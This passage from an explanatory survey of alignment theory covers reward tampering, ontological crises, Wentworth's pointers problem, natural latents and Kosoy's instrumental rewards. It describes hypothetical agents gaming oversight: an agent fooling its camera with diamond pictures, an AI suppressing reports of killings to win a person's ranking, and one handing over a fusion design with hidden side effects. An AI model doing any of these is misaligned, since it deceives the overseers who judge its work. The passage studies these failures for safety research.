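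The fourth agent uses uninfluenceable learning, which means it cannot choose what it will conclude about the intended function. It can still try to learn faster, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The approach also depends on the designer's assumptions about how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. Another version avoids this dependence by using the reward function the user would have provided if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.

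None of this deals with false inputs. In a second grid, the agent's reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area, and it can stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. Using the current reward function to judge plans does not help, because that function gives the pictures a high score. Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is a reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations. In principle, it could reward the agent only for following one exact sequence of moves that completes the task, but a designer who knew that sequence could program the agent to follow it.

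The other remedy, Hibbard's, is a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as its input, so that observations matter only because they inform those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues add two conditions. The reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can look for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must also represent progress on the task, but an agent that learns its model only by predicting observations has no reason to represent anything that will never affect an observation. For example, predicting what the customer will see doesn't require keeping track of the plaque on the departed spacecraft.

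Belief-based rewards do not stop the agent from changing the reward function, so a designer needs to combine them with one of the remedies for that problem. Everitt and colleagues argue that a suitable combination leaves the agent with no incentive for either kind of tampering. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the reward function and the predictive model affect the world only through the agent's actions. It also does not settle how to specify a good reward function.

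### When physics changes under the goal

A reward function that takes an agent's beliefs as input can go wrong when the agent changes its model. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and 10% confident that it is in state 2. The old model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and the new one as (0.1, 0.9). With the same reward function, the agent would start pursuing the opposite goal although nothing in the world had changed.

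Here someone who knew both formats could swap the numbers. The fix is harder when the new model has no counterpart for something the goal refers to. Arbital describes hypothetical designers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. They restrict the agent's hypotheses to universes made of indivisible atoms, and mark each carbon atom in its model with the number 6. Its utility function counts the objects marked 6 that are bound to exactly four others marked 6. This avoids AIXI's problem because the designers know how to find diamonds in every hypothesis the agent can consider.

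Then the agent does experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. None of its hypotheses include these as basic parts of the world, so it looks for the simplest universe of indivisible atoms that would produce the same observations. According to Arbital, this universe would contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. It is unclear what it would do to achieve this, but there is no reason to expect real diamonds.

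Even if the agent can consider nuclear physics, its utility function would still count only indivisible carbon atoms. The agent should conclude that carbon atoms have always been six-proton nuclei surrounded by electrons, and count those instead. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem.

Rebinding may also require a choice that the original goal did not settle. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same kinds of chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts as carbon for making diamonds depends on what the designers care about, and they could not have considered the question before they knew about neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person when we want to know how much to care about chimpanzees.

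A commenter on Arbital's entry objects that the problem arises only because the definition of diamond is written directly into the agent's model. A system that learned what "diamond" refers to from its observations could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This is a good reason not to write definitions by hand, which Arbital also warns against. But it shifts the difficulty to the learning method, which has to distinguish diamonds from pictures of them. Changes other than new physics can also cause trouble. Arbital expects an agent to find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before it discovers anything about what they are made of.

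### Mapping the new model to the old

Peter de Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he proposes a way to resolve it for models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent keeps its old utility function *U*₀ and looks for a map *φ* that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The utility of a new state *s′* is then

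$$U_1(s')=\sum_s \varphi(s\mid s')\,U_0(s)$$

To choose the map, de Blanc introduces a second map from the old states to the new ones. The two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. If the agent translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc's program starts with random maps and adjusts them to reduce the total mismatch.

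In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best result from ten runs of the program maps the new states to the old like this:

| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
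| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as one would hope. But suppose the agent had originally wanted to be at location 2. Under the same map, location 2 would still be worth 1, and the new middle location would be worth about 0.5. If the designers cared about being one step from the left end, as they may have, the middle should be worth 0. The method compares how the two models behave, which doesn't show what the designers had in mind. The same problem would arise with carbon-14.

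De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models. It assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, and it does not cover continuous models or time steps of different lengths. The program also found several different solutions, depending on where it started.

Kosoy raises a further doubt about de Blanc's map in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. Suppose no experiment could distinguish a certain state from a coin flip between two others. If the agent's goal depends only on what experiments could reveal, that state should be worth the average of the other two. She sees no reason to expect de Blanc's map to satisfy this condition.

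### A fixed model that every hypothesis must refine

Kosoy has also proposed a way to avoid translating the goal after a crisis. The designer begins with a simple ontological model that contains the things the goal refers to, and defines the reward as a function of the model's states. The model is deliberately incomplete, allowing a range of probabilities for what happens next after each action in each state. If it fixed every probability, the agent would have nothing left to learn.

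Each of the agent's hypotheses is a more detailed model with an interpretation *ι*, which maps its states to states of the ontological model. Whatever happens in the detailed model must correspond, under *ι*, to something the ontological model allows. If *r* is the reward function, the reward in a detailed state *s* is *r*(*ι*(*s*)), so it is defined under every hypothesis from the start.

The corridor shows how this differs from de Blanc's method. An ontological model for it could have three states: the left end, the right end and anywhere between them. An agent that moves right from between the ends may reach the right end or stay between them, and the model allows any probability for each outcome. Corridors with four and five locations therefore both fit the model. An agent that discovers the fifth location shifts its probability from the four-location hypothesis to the five-location one,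 and "the right end" keeps its meaning. If the designer wanted the agent to stand one step from the left end, the model would need a separate state for that location. Under the natural interpretation, the middle of the longer corridor would then be worth 0 rather than about 0.5.

For diamonds, the ontological model could contain carbon atoms and bonds without specifying what atoms are made of. Under a nuclear hypothesis, a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, would count as a carbon atom. The agent can then learn new physics without losing its goal, as long as the new physics still has something that behaves like carbon atoms and bonds.

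The designer has to get the ontological model right at the beginning, because it never changes. If the world does not fit the model at all, as with the person who wants ghosts to be happy, no true hypothesis can refine it. Several interpretations may also fit equally well. For example, two hypotheses could agree about all of nuclear physics and predict the same observations, while only one counts carbon-14 as carbon. The agent could not determine by experiment which is right, so its choice would depend on the probabilities it started with. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when its hypotheses differ in this way.

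## The pointers problem: what another mind's concepts refer to

De Blanc's map translates a goal from an agent's old world model to its new one. Something similar has to happen whenever one mind tries to help another. A person who asks an AI system to look after their friends thinks in terms of their own world model, while the AI uses a different and possibly much better one. Wentworth calls the difficulty of translating between them the pointers problem. Kosoy, who reviewed his essay, finds the question important but not especially new, because it is so close to de Blanc's ontological crisis. In practice, though, de Blanc's program has access to both models and can adjust the map until they agree, whereas a helper can observe the person's behavior, and perhaps their brain, but not their model. Even the person's introspection gives only a partial and unreliable view of it.

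### A goal in someone else's terms

*The Pointers Problem* starts from a deliberately easy case. In place of a real human, Wentworth puts an agent that reasons perfectly with probabilities. Its world model *M* is a network of causes and effects, and its utility *u* is a function of the variables *X* in this network, most of them latent. The agent chooses the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;E_M\big[u(X)\mid do(a)\big]$$

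The notation *do*(*a*) means that the agent counts only what the action causes. Carrying an umbrella is a sign of rain but does not cause it, so an agent that dislikes rain has no reason to leave the umbrella at home. The subscript *M*, which matters more here, means that the average is taken over the possibilities in the agent's own model, and *u* is defined only within that model.

The pointers problem arises when a helper's model differs from the agent's. The problem is to find which variables in the helper's model or in the physical world, or which functions of them, correspond to the agent's latent variables, if any do. It also requires defining "correspond" precisely enough to turn the answer into an objective for a machine.

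Someone who thinks about a tree believes they are thinking about a thing in the garden, not a latent variable in their own model. Wentworth argues that such variables often do point to something in the world. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree reveals something about the next. But the concept of a perpetual motion machine probably points to nothing.

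### Four ways for a helper to go wrong

An AI could try to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. Suppose world A has no mass killings, world B has mass killings that make the news, and world C has mass killings that nobody reports. The person sees a few dozen pictures from each world. They put B last and rank A and C about equally, because nothing in the pictures from C looks wrong. Wentworth writes that the AI may conclude that people prefer atrocities to go unreported. If suppressing news is easier than preventing killings, an AI that optimizes this ranking will bring about C.

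The AI has read the ranking correctly, but it has learned the person's estimate of each world's value, which goes wrong where evidence is missing. This diagnosis assumes that there is a true value from which the estimate can differ. The pointers problem is the question of what that value is.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank those. A person who understood the actions would rank "suppress the news" low, but they would have to work out the expected utility of each action under their own model, which requires a lot of processing power and a model that predicts well. Their model must also be able to represent the action. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which someone in a premodern society might have had no way to think about. It is also hard to say what a good model is, because people usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations,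 but here it has to be right about latent variables.

A third approach is to watch what the person does and infer what they value. But even a perfectly rational agent's behavior is consistent with many different values. The doctor who chose between two treatments for one patient would make the same choice if they valued everybody's well-being equally, if they cared only about the patient, or if they were pleased by the misery of everyone else. Because the choice affects only the patient, it gives no evidence of how the doctor feels about other people. A helper more powerful than the doctor might well affect those people, and would then have to guess what the doctor wants for them.

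One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that people do reveal how they value strangers, for example when they give $100 to a charity that provides clean water in Africa. The gift is some evidence, but it could come from a concern for clean water, a concern for Africa or a wish to be generous. A helper with a million dollars would do something different with it for each motive.

The remaining case is the person who wants ghosts to be happy, although there are no ghosts. In a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, Demski gives an example that makes it harder for an AI to ignore this wish and attend only to the others. He imagines a community in which people explain honesty, diligence and the ban on murdering relatives by what would please their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they would eventually settle on something else to believe. But they don't now trust that their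 new beliefs would be good, so a helper cannot simply predict their reaction and treat it as what they wanted all along.

Their behavior doesn't settle the question either. As another reader pointed out, someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also be doing it to fit in with the neighbors, or because they like incense. Only some of these motives would remain if they learned that ghosts don't exist.

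### Between a bad model and an undefined goal

The helper needs a model to plan with, and Wentworth describes a dilemma over which one to use. If it uses the person's model, the goal is well defined but the predictions may be wrong. Its own model predicts better but may not contain the variables the goal refers to. Improving the helper's model does not solve this, because the faulty concepts are in the person's model, which the designers cannot choose.

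Demski illustrates the dilemma with depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, bad sleep and so on, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce each other, with no single cause. Suppose people could think about depression only in the first way, while an AI had a detailed model of the links between the problems and no variable called "depression". In the people's model, a treatment that only improves sleep relieves a symptom without treating the illness, whereas in the AI's model, better sleep may lift mood, which improves sleep further, and the other problems may ease as well. If the AI planned with the people's model, it would pass over a treatment that works, but if it planned with its own, it would have nothing to count as success. It should also not adopt the goal of *convincing* people that depression is gone.

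Wentworth looks for a faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, partly because there may be no good translation, and he would want the helper to recognize this instead of using the least bad one. He proposes starting from the point of view of the person who wants help. That person might meet a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression that has led to better treatments. They could reasonably trust the psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed over their own, even if they couldn't follow the theory. Demski suggests that an AI should likewise use models that people believe track the things they care about. The person must expect the AI's estimate to match the truth. If it only had to match the person's own estimate, the AI could succeed by fooling them.

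This leads him to argue that a helper should adopt a person's prior as well as their utility function. A prior is the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any evidence. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person does not trust that belief, the AI's plans can be unacceptable to the person even if it has their values exactly right. If the person does trust the AI's learned model, an AI that reasons from the person's prior will trust it too, so it can still use that model.

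Many readers disliked a similar suggestion Demski had made before, because actual human beliefs are full of mistakes. He answers that the helper should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, rather than the one that best fits their behavior or one read out of their brains. People already have experience of losing concepts they cared about and deciding what to care about instead, and the AI should learn how they think this ought to be done. This gives a sensible account of the ghosts, but much of the difficulty now lies in finding out what people would endorse on reflection, and Demski doesn't offer a procedure for that.

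Kosoy agrees that the helper should use the person's prior, but asks how a helper with the same prior and goal could do better than the person. The helper can infer the prior and goal only if the person already acts nearly optimally given both. She answers that the helper has different ways of observing and acting, including a computer that it can program. In her formalism, access to the computer in effect gives the helper a richer set of hypotheses than the person has. She also points out that people keep learning, so they don't have one fixed world model, and what Wentworth calls the person's model is better seen as a prior over many models.

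### Problems that come with it

Demski wrote his follow-up because he found that people who discussed the pointers problem often had different difficulties in mind. He thinks Wentworth was mostly concerned with mismatched ontologies, and partly with people lacking the processing power to evaluate their own values. Addressing the second concern requires saying what it would mean to evaluate those values better. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has hypothesized that every truly terrible world has some flaw that could be explained to a person and would make them reject it. If so, a system that searched for objections could reveal the unreported killings, even though no person could inspect the whole world. Wentworth adds that because people choose by comparing options, they need help comparing options that differ in more complicated ways.

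A person's values may also be impossible to identify from their behavior, even if the person and the AI share an ontology. Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations does not fix this, and that a learner can easily infer the exact opposite of the person's values. Giving the AI more assumptions about how people think may help, since people often work out what others want.

The designers might then give up on describing human values and tell the AI to pursue whatever people value. Demski calls this a compressed pointer because the instruction can be much shorter than the values it refers to. But the AI could satisfy the instruction by changing people so that they value something easier. The designers could tell it to serve people's values as they are at this moment, but then its goal keeps shifting as those values change. Another proposal, which Demski thinks also comes from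 Armstrong, is to have the AI plan as if it could not influence what people value. This can lead to plans that make no sense in the real world. In Demski's example, an AI must not manipulate its creator, Sally, who is in a room with Ben. Both hear the same words and would react in the same way, but the AI's model treats Sally as immune to persuasion, so the AI plans for them to react differently.

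### When a translation must exist

None of this establishes when two minds can expect to share a concept, which has largely been the subject of Wentworth's research since 2020. He works from what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, breaks it into two claims. The first is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system is a small summary of all its detail, and that these summaries are the concepts people use. The second is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same concepts.

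*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when this has to happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have models with different latent variables, but both models cover the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and give the same probabilities for them. The paper calls these parts observables, though nobody has to observe them. In one example, they are the positions and velocities of the molecules in two regions of a gas.

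A latent variable Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

It is redundant if either part alone is enough to determine it. Written with conditional entropy *H*, the average number of bits of uncertainty left about one thing after learning another, this is

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

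A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. Anyone can estimate it from a single region, and once they know it, the details of one region reveal almost nothing more about a distant one.

The theorem assumes that both agents' latents mediate. Alice can then be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is also redundant. Redundancy is enough because, once Bob's latent is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, yet Alice's latent can be computed from either one with the same result. Two independent quantities always agree only if neither varies, so Alice's latent is fixed too. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use the whole of *X*₁ as his latent, since *X*₁ accounts for everything it shares with *X*₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁,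 and because Bob could have used *X*₂ instead, it must also be a function of *X*₂.

For example, suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody picks a coin and tosses it in two batches of ten. Alice's latent is the kind of coin. It mediates exactly, because once she knows the kind, she learns nothing more about one batch from seeing the other. It is also very nearly redundant, because seeing either batch reduces her uncertainty about the kind from one bit to about 0.003 bits on average. Bob may never have heard of the two kinds and may think only about where the metal is heaviest. But if the two batches are independent given his latent, it must still reveal the kind of coin almost perfectly.

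"Almost" has a precise meaning here. If Bob's latent mediates exactly and the redundancy of Alice's is off by at most *ε* bits, then

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{Bob}})\le 2\varepsilon$$

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most tosses in each batch were heads. The two majorities nearly always match unless the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

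The translation works in only one direction. Somebody who knows the bias can predict the majority, but "mostly heads" could mean a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. The majority is redundant but does not mediate between the batches. Somebody who already knows "mostly heads" still learns from 900 heads in the first batch that about 900 are likely in the second.

### How far natural latents reach

The theorem makes no assumptions about how Bob's mind works, which matters if his concepts might be alien. Its other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into parts, and the division affects how much accuracy the theorem guarantees. Treating each of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as a separate part gives a poor guarantee, while treating them as two groups of 500 gives a much better one. Alice and Bob must also agree on the probabilities. If both have plenty of data,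 learning should bring their probabilities close together. But no data will ever arrive about the hull of the departed spacecraft, so agreement about the plaque has to come from what both believe about how metal objects behave in general.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so it may not cover rare events like the hidden killings. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so a translation accurate to within 0.12 bits could leave it out of Bob's model. A translation that covers the rare disasters people most want a helper to avoid would need far smaller errors than in the coin example.

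It is also unclear how many of the things people value are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by a researcher who is learning the theory, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a list of test cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. A reader suggests adding honesty. Ant traps work by making ants believe they are carrying food home, yet people don't usually call it dishonest to set one. If the concept of honesty applies only between beings who deal with each other as rough equals, a much more capable AI could share the concept and still not apply it to people.

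Wentworth claims only partial progress. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, he calls natural latents a foothold and says that he and Lorell are looking for the next one. The theory indicates which information has to pass between parts of the world, but it gives little information about how a mind will represent that information or about the laws that connect high-level variables, such as the gas laws. He hopes to learn more by training neural networks on real-world data and looking for what all the networks represent. One commenter argues that he is generalizing from too few examples, and another that a complete theory of concepts is no more likely than a formula for a strong economy.

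### Does understanding language solve it?

Since Wentworth wrote his essay, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have become very good at working out what people mean. According to *alignment is proven tractable*, most discussion of AI risk before about 2022 assumed that nobody could convey their meaning or values to a computer, and the field has not revisited its arguments since this stopped being true. The post calls the problem tractable, not solved. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* quotes a more optimistic view, that the most efficient way for a system to become capable involves learning basically all human concepts, which makes it much easier to get the system to behave well. Some specialists have changed their minds about the danger. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention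 Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Wentworth had answered an early version of this argument in the discussion under his essay. Suppose training rewards an AI whenever a person presses a button, and the person offers to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly, including the unspoken wish that the generator be safe. It can still hand over a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. The AI will act on what the person means only if the training signal depends on that meaning, and here the signal depends on the button press.

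The commenter he was answering granted this but thought it was a different problem. One could talk with an alien about happiness until both meant the same thing by the word, and the alien might still not care whether humans were happy. On this view, the alien has the pointer and lacks only the motivation. Wentworth replied that it isn't enough for the AI to have a matching concept somewhere, because the designers need to know *which* of its variables that is, or have some other way to single it out. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the pointers problem. But if the commenter's definition is the better one, fluent language models have solved a good part of the problem for ordinary concepts, and the remaining difficulty should be called something else.

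People also disagree about who believed what. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, says he always expected a very intelligent system to understand humans. Others reply that they never claimed otherwise. They argue that getting a system to give sensible answers to questions about what people value was supposed to take a lot of work, and it didn't. Soares thinks the hard part is singling out concepts that would still be worth pursuing if a powerful system optimized for them, and that such answers don't address it. An AI that knows to call an ambulance when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire has shown good sense about a familiar kind of situation.

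In *The Plan*, Wentworth prefers to connect understanding with motivation by searching an AI's internal concepts for a good target, then redirecting its planning towards that target. This needs both a theory of concepts and an AI whose planning works equally well for any goal. One commenter doubts that minds are built like this, and asks whether a small change to someone's brain could make them spend 50 years alone on an island working mainly on one problem in number theory. The commenter argues that the person would keep asking themselves why they were doing it, and that the ability to ask such questions is part of what makes someone good at mathematics. Another commenter points out that people can easily plan for goals they only imagine having, and that these plans are not much worse than usual. That suggests planning can be redirected for a few minutes, but not necessarily for 50 years.

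Even a system that had the right concept and cared about it would have to extend it to situations nobody has encountered. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) argues that a language model has no examples of superintelligent AI in its training data, so it must extrapolate how a well-behaved one would act. People who reflected on the same question might reach a different answer, because reflection is a different process from the model's extrapolation.

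### If people have no utility function

That argument assumes that people would reach a definite conclusion. Several critics doubt this, and in particular that a person has a utility function for a helper to find. One describes human values as many separate influences on decisions, each active only in some circumstances. Someone who stopped believing in ghosts would lose the few influences that involve ghosts but would still protect their family as before. Another critic finds it odd to say an AI has an "approximate" version of human values when there is no exact version to approximate.

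This is a fair criticism of the idealized agent, but it does not remove the pointers problem. Wentworth chose a perfect utility maximizer to rule out human confusion as the cause, and the problem still arose. A person with a loose collection of wishes still wants their friends to be happy, and happiness is still a latent variable in their model. But if a person's values are vague or conflict, more than one translation may count as successful, and the person must have some say in which one the helper uses. Demski, who rejects utility functions, reaches much the same conclusion when he says helpers should learn how people think their concepts should change.

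## When a hidden reward can be learned and what it is worth to observe it

An agent may fully understand its goal and still not know which actions achieve it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it finds out by trying actions and observing the reward. An agent whose reward is hidden needs other evidence, which is not always available.

Kosoy gives an extreme example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. An agent has two actions and makes the same observation at every step, whichever action it takes. Under one hypothesis, the first action always earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. Under the other hypothesis, the rewards are reversed. The agent can switch actions at any time, so no mistake is permanent. But it can never learn which hypothesis is true, and the best behavior under one is the worst under the other.

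Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed, preserves the expected utility of every policy but not its regret, which is the expected utility an agent loses by not knowing the true environment from the start. Kaelbling and colleagues made this kind of replacement with belief states. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the replacement gives each action a reward of 0.5.

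Regret is how much less the learner earns than a reference agent that knows which hypothesis is true. With the original reward, the reference agent earns 1 at every step and the learner earns 0.5 on average, so the learner's regret grows by 0.5 per step forever. With the replacement reward, the reference agent still knows how its observations will unfold, but its reward is calculated as if it did not know which hypothesis was true. It therefore also earns 0.5, and the learner's regret is zero.

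This matters because regret is a standard measure of learning. An agent is learning a task if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. With the averaged reward, an agent that has learned nothing has zero regret. Kosoy adds that the averaged reward is a more complicated function than the original, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to maximize it.

### Rewards that an experiment can measure

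The two-hypothesis problem arises because the goal gives different values to states that no observation can tell apart. Kosoy contrasts this with the case of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice will probably never see the result, but somebody could measure the difference that the person's survival makes. Her goal would have this problem if she instead cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition affected nothing in the world.

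Kosoy's remedy is to define rewards on instrumental states. An instrumental state is a complete set of predictions, which gives the probability of every sequence of observations that could follow each course of action. Two situations with the same predictions are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

An instrumental reward function *R* assigns a number to each instrumental state *θ* and meets two conditions. One concerns mixtures:

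$$R\big(p\,\theta_1+(1-p)\,\theta_2\big)=p\,R(\theta_1)+(1-p)\,R(\theta_2)$$

The state on the left behaves like *θ*₁ with probability *p* and like *θ*₂ otherwise. This is the rule for states that no experiment can distinguish from a lottery, and Kosoy doubted that de Blanc's map would follow it. The function must also be continuous, so predictions about very distant steps can change the reward only very slightly.

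She then proves that these are exactly the rewards an agent can measure. An experiment in her sense is a policy *π* that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score *r* for the history *h* that it produces. For every instrumental reward function there is an experiment such that

$$R(\theta)=E_{\theta,\pi}\big[r(h)\big]$$

and every experiment defines an instrumental reward function in this way. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the reward, meaning that if the agent could repeat the experiment many times from the same state, the scores would average out to the right value. A single score may be far off. It also describes the state in which the experiment began, which may no longer exist when the experiment ends.

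Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips. Clippy has a box containing scrap metal, some mechanical arms and a few mice that run around and disrupt things. It controls the arms with levers on the outside, and sounds from the box give only hints of what is happening. Clippy can open a shutter and look through a window, but this makes the arms move chaotically and ruin whatever they have made. By looking occasionally, it can learn which lever movements produce paperclips. But to have paperclips, it must keep the shutter closed most of the time, when it can't see them.

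A reward can be hidden even when the agent sees the complete state. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball's position and color, but it doesn't know which color is heavier until it weighs some.

For situations like the robot's, Kosoy proves an upper limit on regret. Her algorithm picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then runs the reward experiment and updates its beliefs. The result assumes the experiment takes a limited time on average and there are no traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. In the long run, the limit depends on how varied the possible reward functions are, not on how complicated the environment could be, although Kosoy warns that the environment's complexity may matter a lot in practice.

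By this standard, the spacecraft customer's reward can depend on the name until launch, because an inspection can show whether it is aboard. After launch, nothing the customer observes will depend on the name, so an instrumental reward function cannot depend on it either. Kosoy also considers "semi-instrumental" rewards, which depend on the agent's past observations as well as its present state. An agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate these rewards again. They are also so flexible that any behavior, however foolish, is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward function.

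### Goals that outlast the agent

Death is usually a trap, and it creates another difficulty for instrumental rewards. Kosoy imagines a robot bodyguard that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. It seems reasonable for the robot to do this, but its reward would then depend on what happens after it stops observing anything. A person who makes a will has the same kind of goal.

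The simplest way to include death in the model is to add a special observation that the agent receives at every step after dying and never before. All deaths then lead to the same predictions, so they are a single instrumental state with a single reward, and the agent cannot prefer dying to save someone over dying for nothing.

One solution Kosoy considers is for the agent's model to treat the agent as a ghost that keeps observing the world after its death but can no longer affect it. This might happen by itself if the agent is connected to a camera, because the simplest prediction may be that the video continues after the agent shuts down. She thinks this is too fragile to rely on. The designers could instead go back to giving different rewards to states that no observation can tell apart, so that many kinds of death look the same but differ in value. The agent could then choose sensibly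 given its beliefs, but it would not be guaranteed to learn.

The approach Kosoy finds most promising gives the agent an advisor who already knows which traps are worth entering. She expects a guarantee of learning to be possible in this case but leaves the proof for later. Such an agent would also help its advisor shut it down if the advisor tried to. Kosoy speculates that human self-sacrifice works similarly, with society as the advisor. This would explain one person dying for others, but not humanity as a whole sacrificing itself.

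### What a look is worth

An experiment that reveals the reward may cost more than it is worth. The value of information, which the decision theorist Ronald Howard introduced in the 1960s, is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing. If a check can have various results *y*, its value is

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a E[U\mid a,y]\;-\;\max_a E[U\mid a]$$

The sum is what the agent expects if it sees the result and then picks the best action, and the last term is what it expects if it picks now.

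Suppose exactly one of two options, A and B, is right. The agent gets a reward of 10 for choosing the right one and nothing otherwise, and it is 60% confident in A. If it acts immediately, it should choose A, with an expected reward of 6. A perfect check would let it always choose correctly and get 10, so the check is worth 4.

Now suppose the check is right only 80% of the time, whichever option is correct. It points to A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and when it does, the agent's confidence in A rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. When it points to B, the agent's confidence in B rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. In both cases the agent should follow the check. It will be right 80% of the time and earn 8 on average, so the check is worth 2.

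A single check that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because even if it points to B, the agent ends up equally confident in A and B and gains nothing by switching from A. If two independent checks of this kind both point to B, however, the agent should switch, so having both raises its expected payoff from 6 to 6.48. An agent that evaluated checks one at a time would have no reason to run the first.

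Information is worth more when the agent can reuse it. The 80% check is worth 2 for a single choice, so it isn't worth buying if it costs 3. If the agent will face the same choice 20 times, and the same option is right every time, the check is worth 2 each time, or 40 in total. If the right option were drawn afresh before each choice, one check would still be worth only 2.

A result that does not depend on the target is worth nothing, however often the agent reuses it. If each result is just as likely whichever option is right, the agent's confidence stays at 60% after seeing it. The best action is still A, so the two terms in the formula are equal and the value is zero. For example, the company's photograph of a plaque is worth nothing to a customer who remembers that everyone gets one. In Kosoy's two-hypothesis example, knowing the truth would be worth 0.5 at every step, but every experiment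 the agent can perform is worth nothing.

If looking changes only the agent's beliefs, it never has negative value for an agent like this, because the agent can always ignore the result. But when Clippy opens the shutter, paperclips are also ruined, and that loss must be subtracted from the value of the information.

Several researchers have built this calculation into AI agents. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) uses it to save computation by planning without observations when the agent can act well without them. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) uses stored experience to estimate the value of a piece of information, comparing the best return the agent could achieve with it and without it. It uses the agent's best possible return rather than its current return because an agent that has not learned to use the information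 gains nothing from seeing it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to questions an AI assistant could ask its user.

Without suitable training, a language model can get this trade-off badly wrong. In one task from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an agent had to choose one of 14 options and could inspect them first, but inspections reduced its final score. The original model and a version trained on such tasks both found the same leading option, worth 93.29, after a few inspections. The original model went on to inspect all 14, which reduced its score by 134 to −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, which reduced its score by 27 to 66.29. In a different task, the original model committed too early, before it had looked at all the items.

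A designer can also decide in advance what an agent will be able to see. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, give the example of an agent that starts at random on a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. If it always knows where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two sensors give the same average if the designer puts them in the other two squares of the right-hand column, because the agent can go down when it detects a sensor and right when it doesn't. With the sensors in the middle and right-hand squares of the top row, the average rises to 2.75. Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind, but that one can if the agent's action may depend only on its current observation.

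### Paying to see the reward

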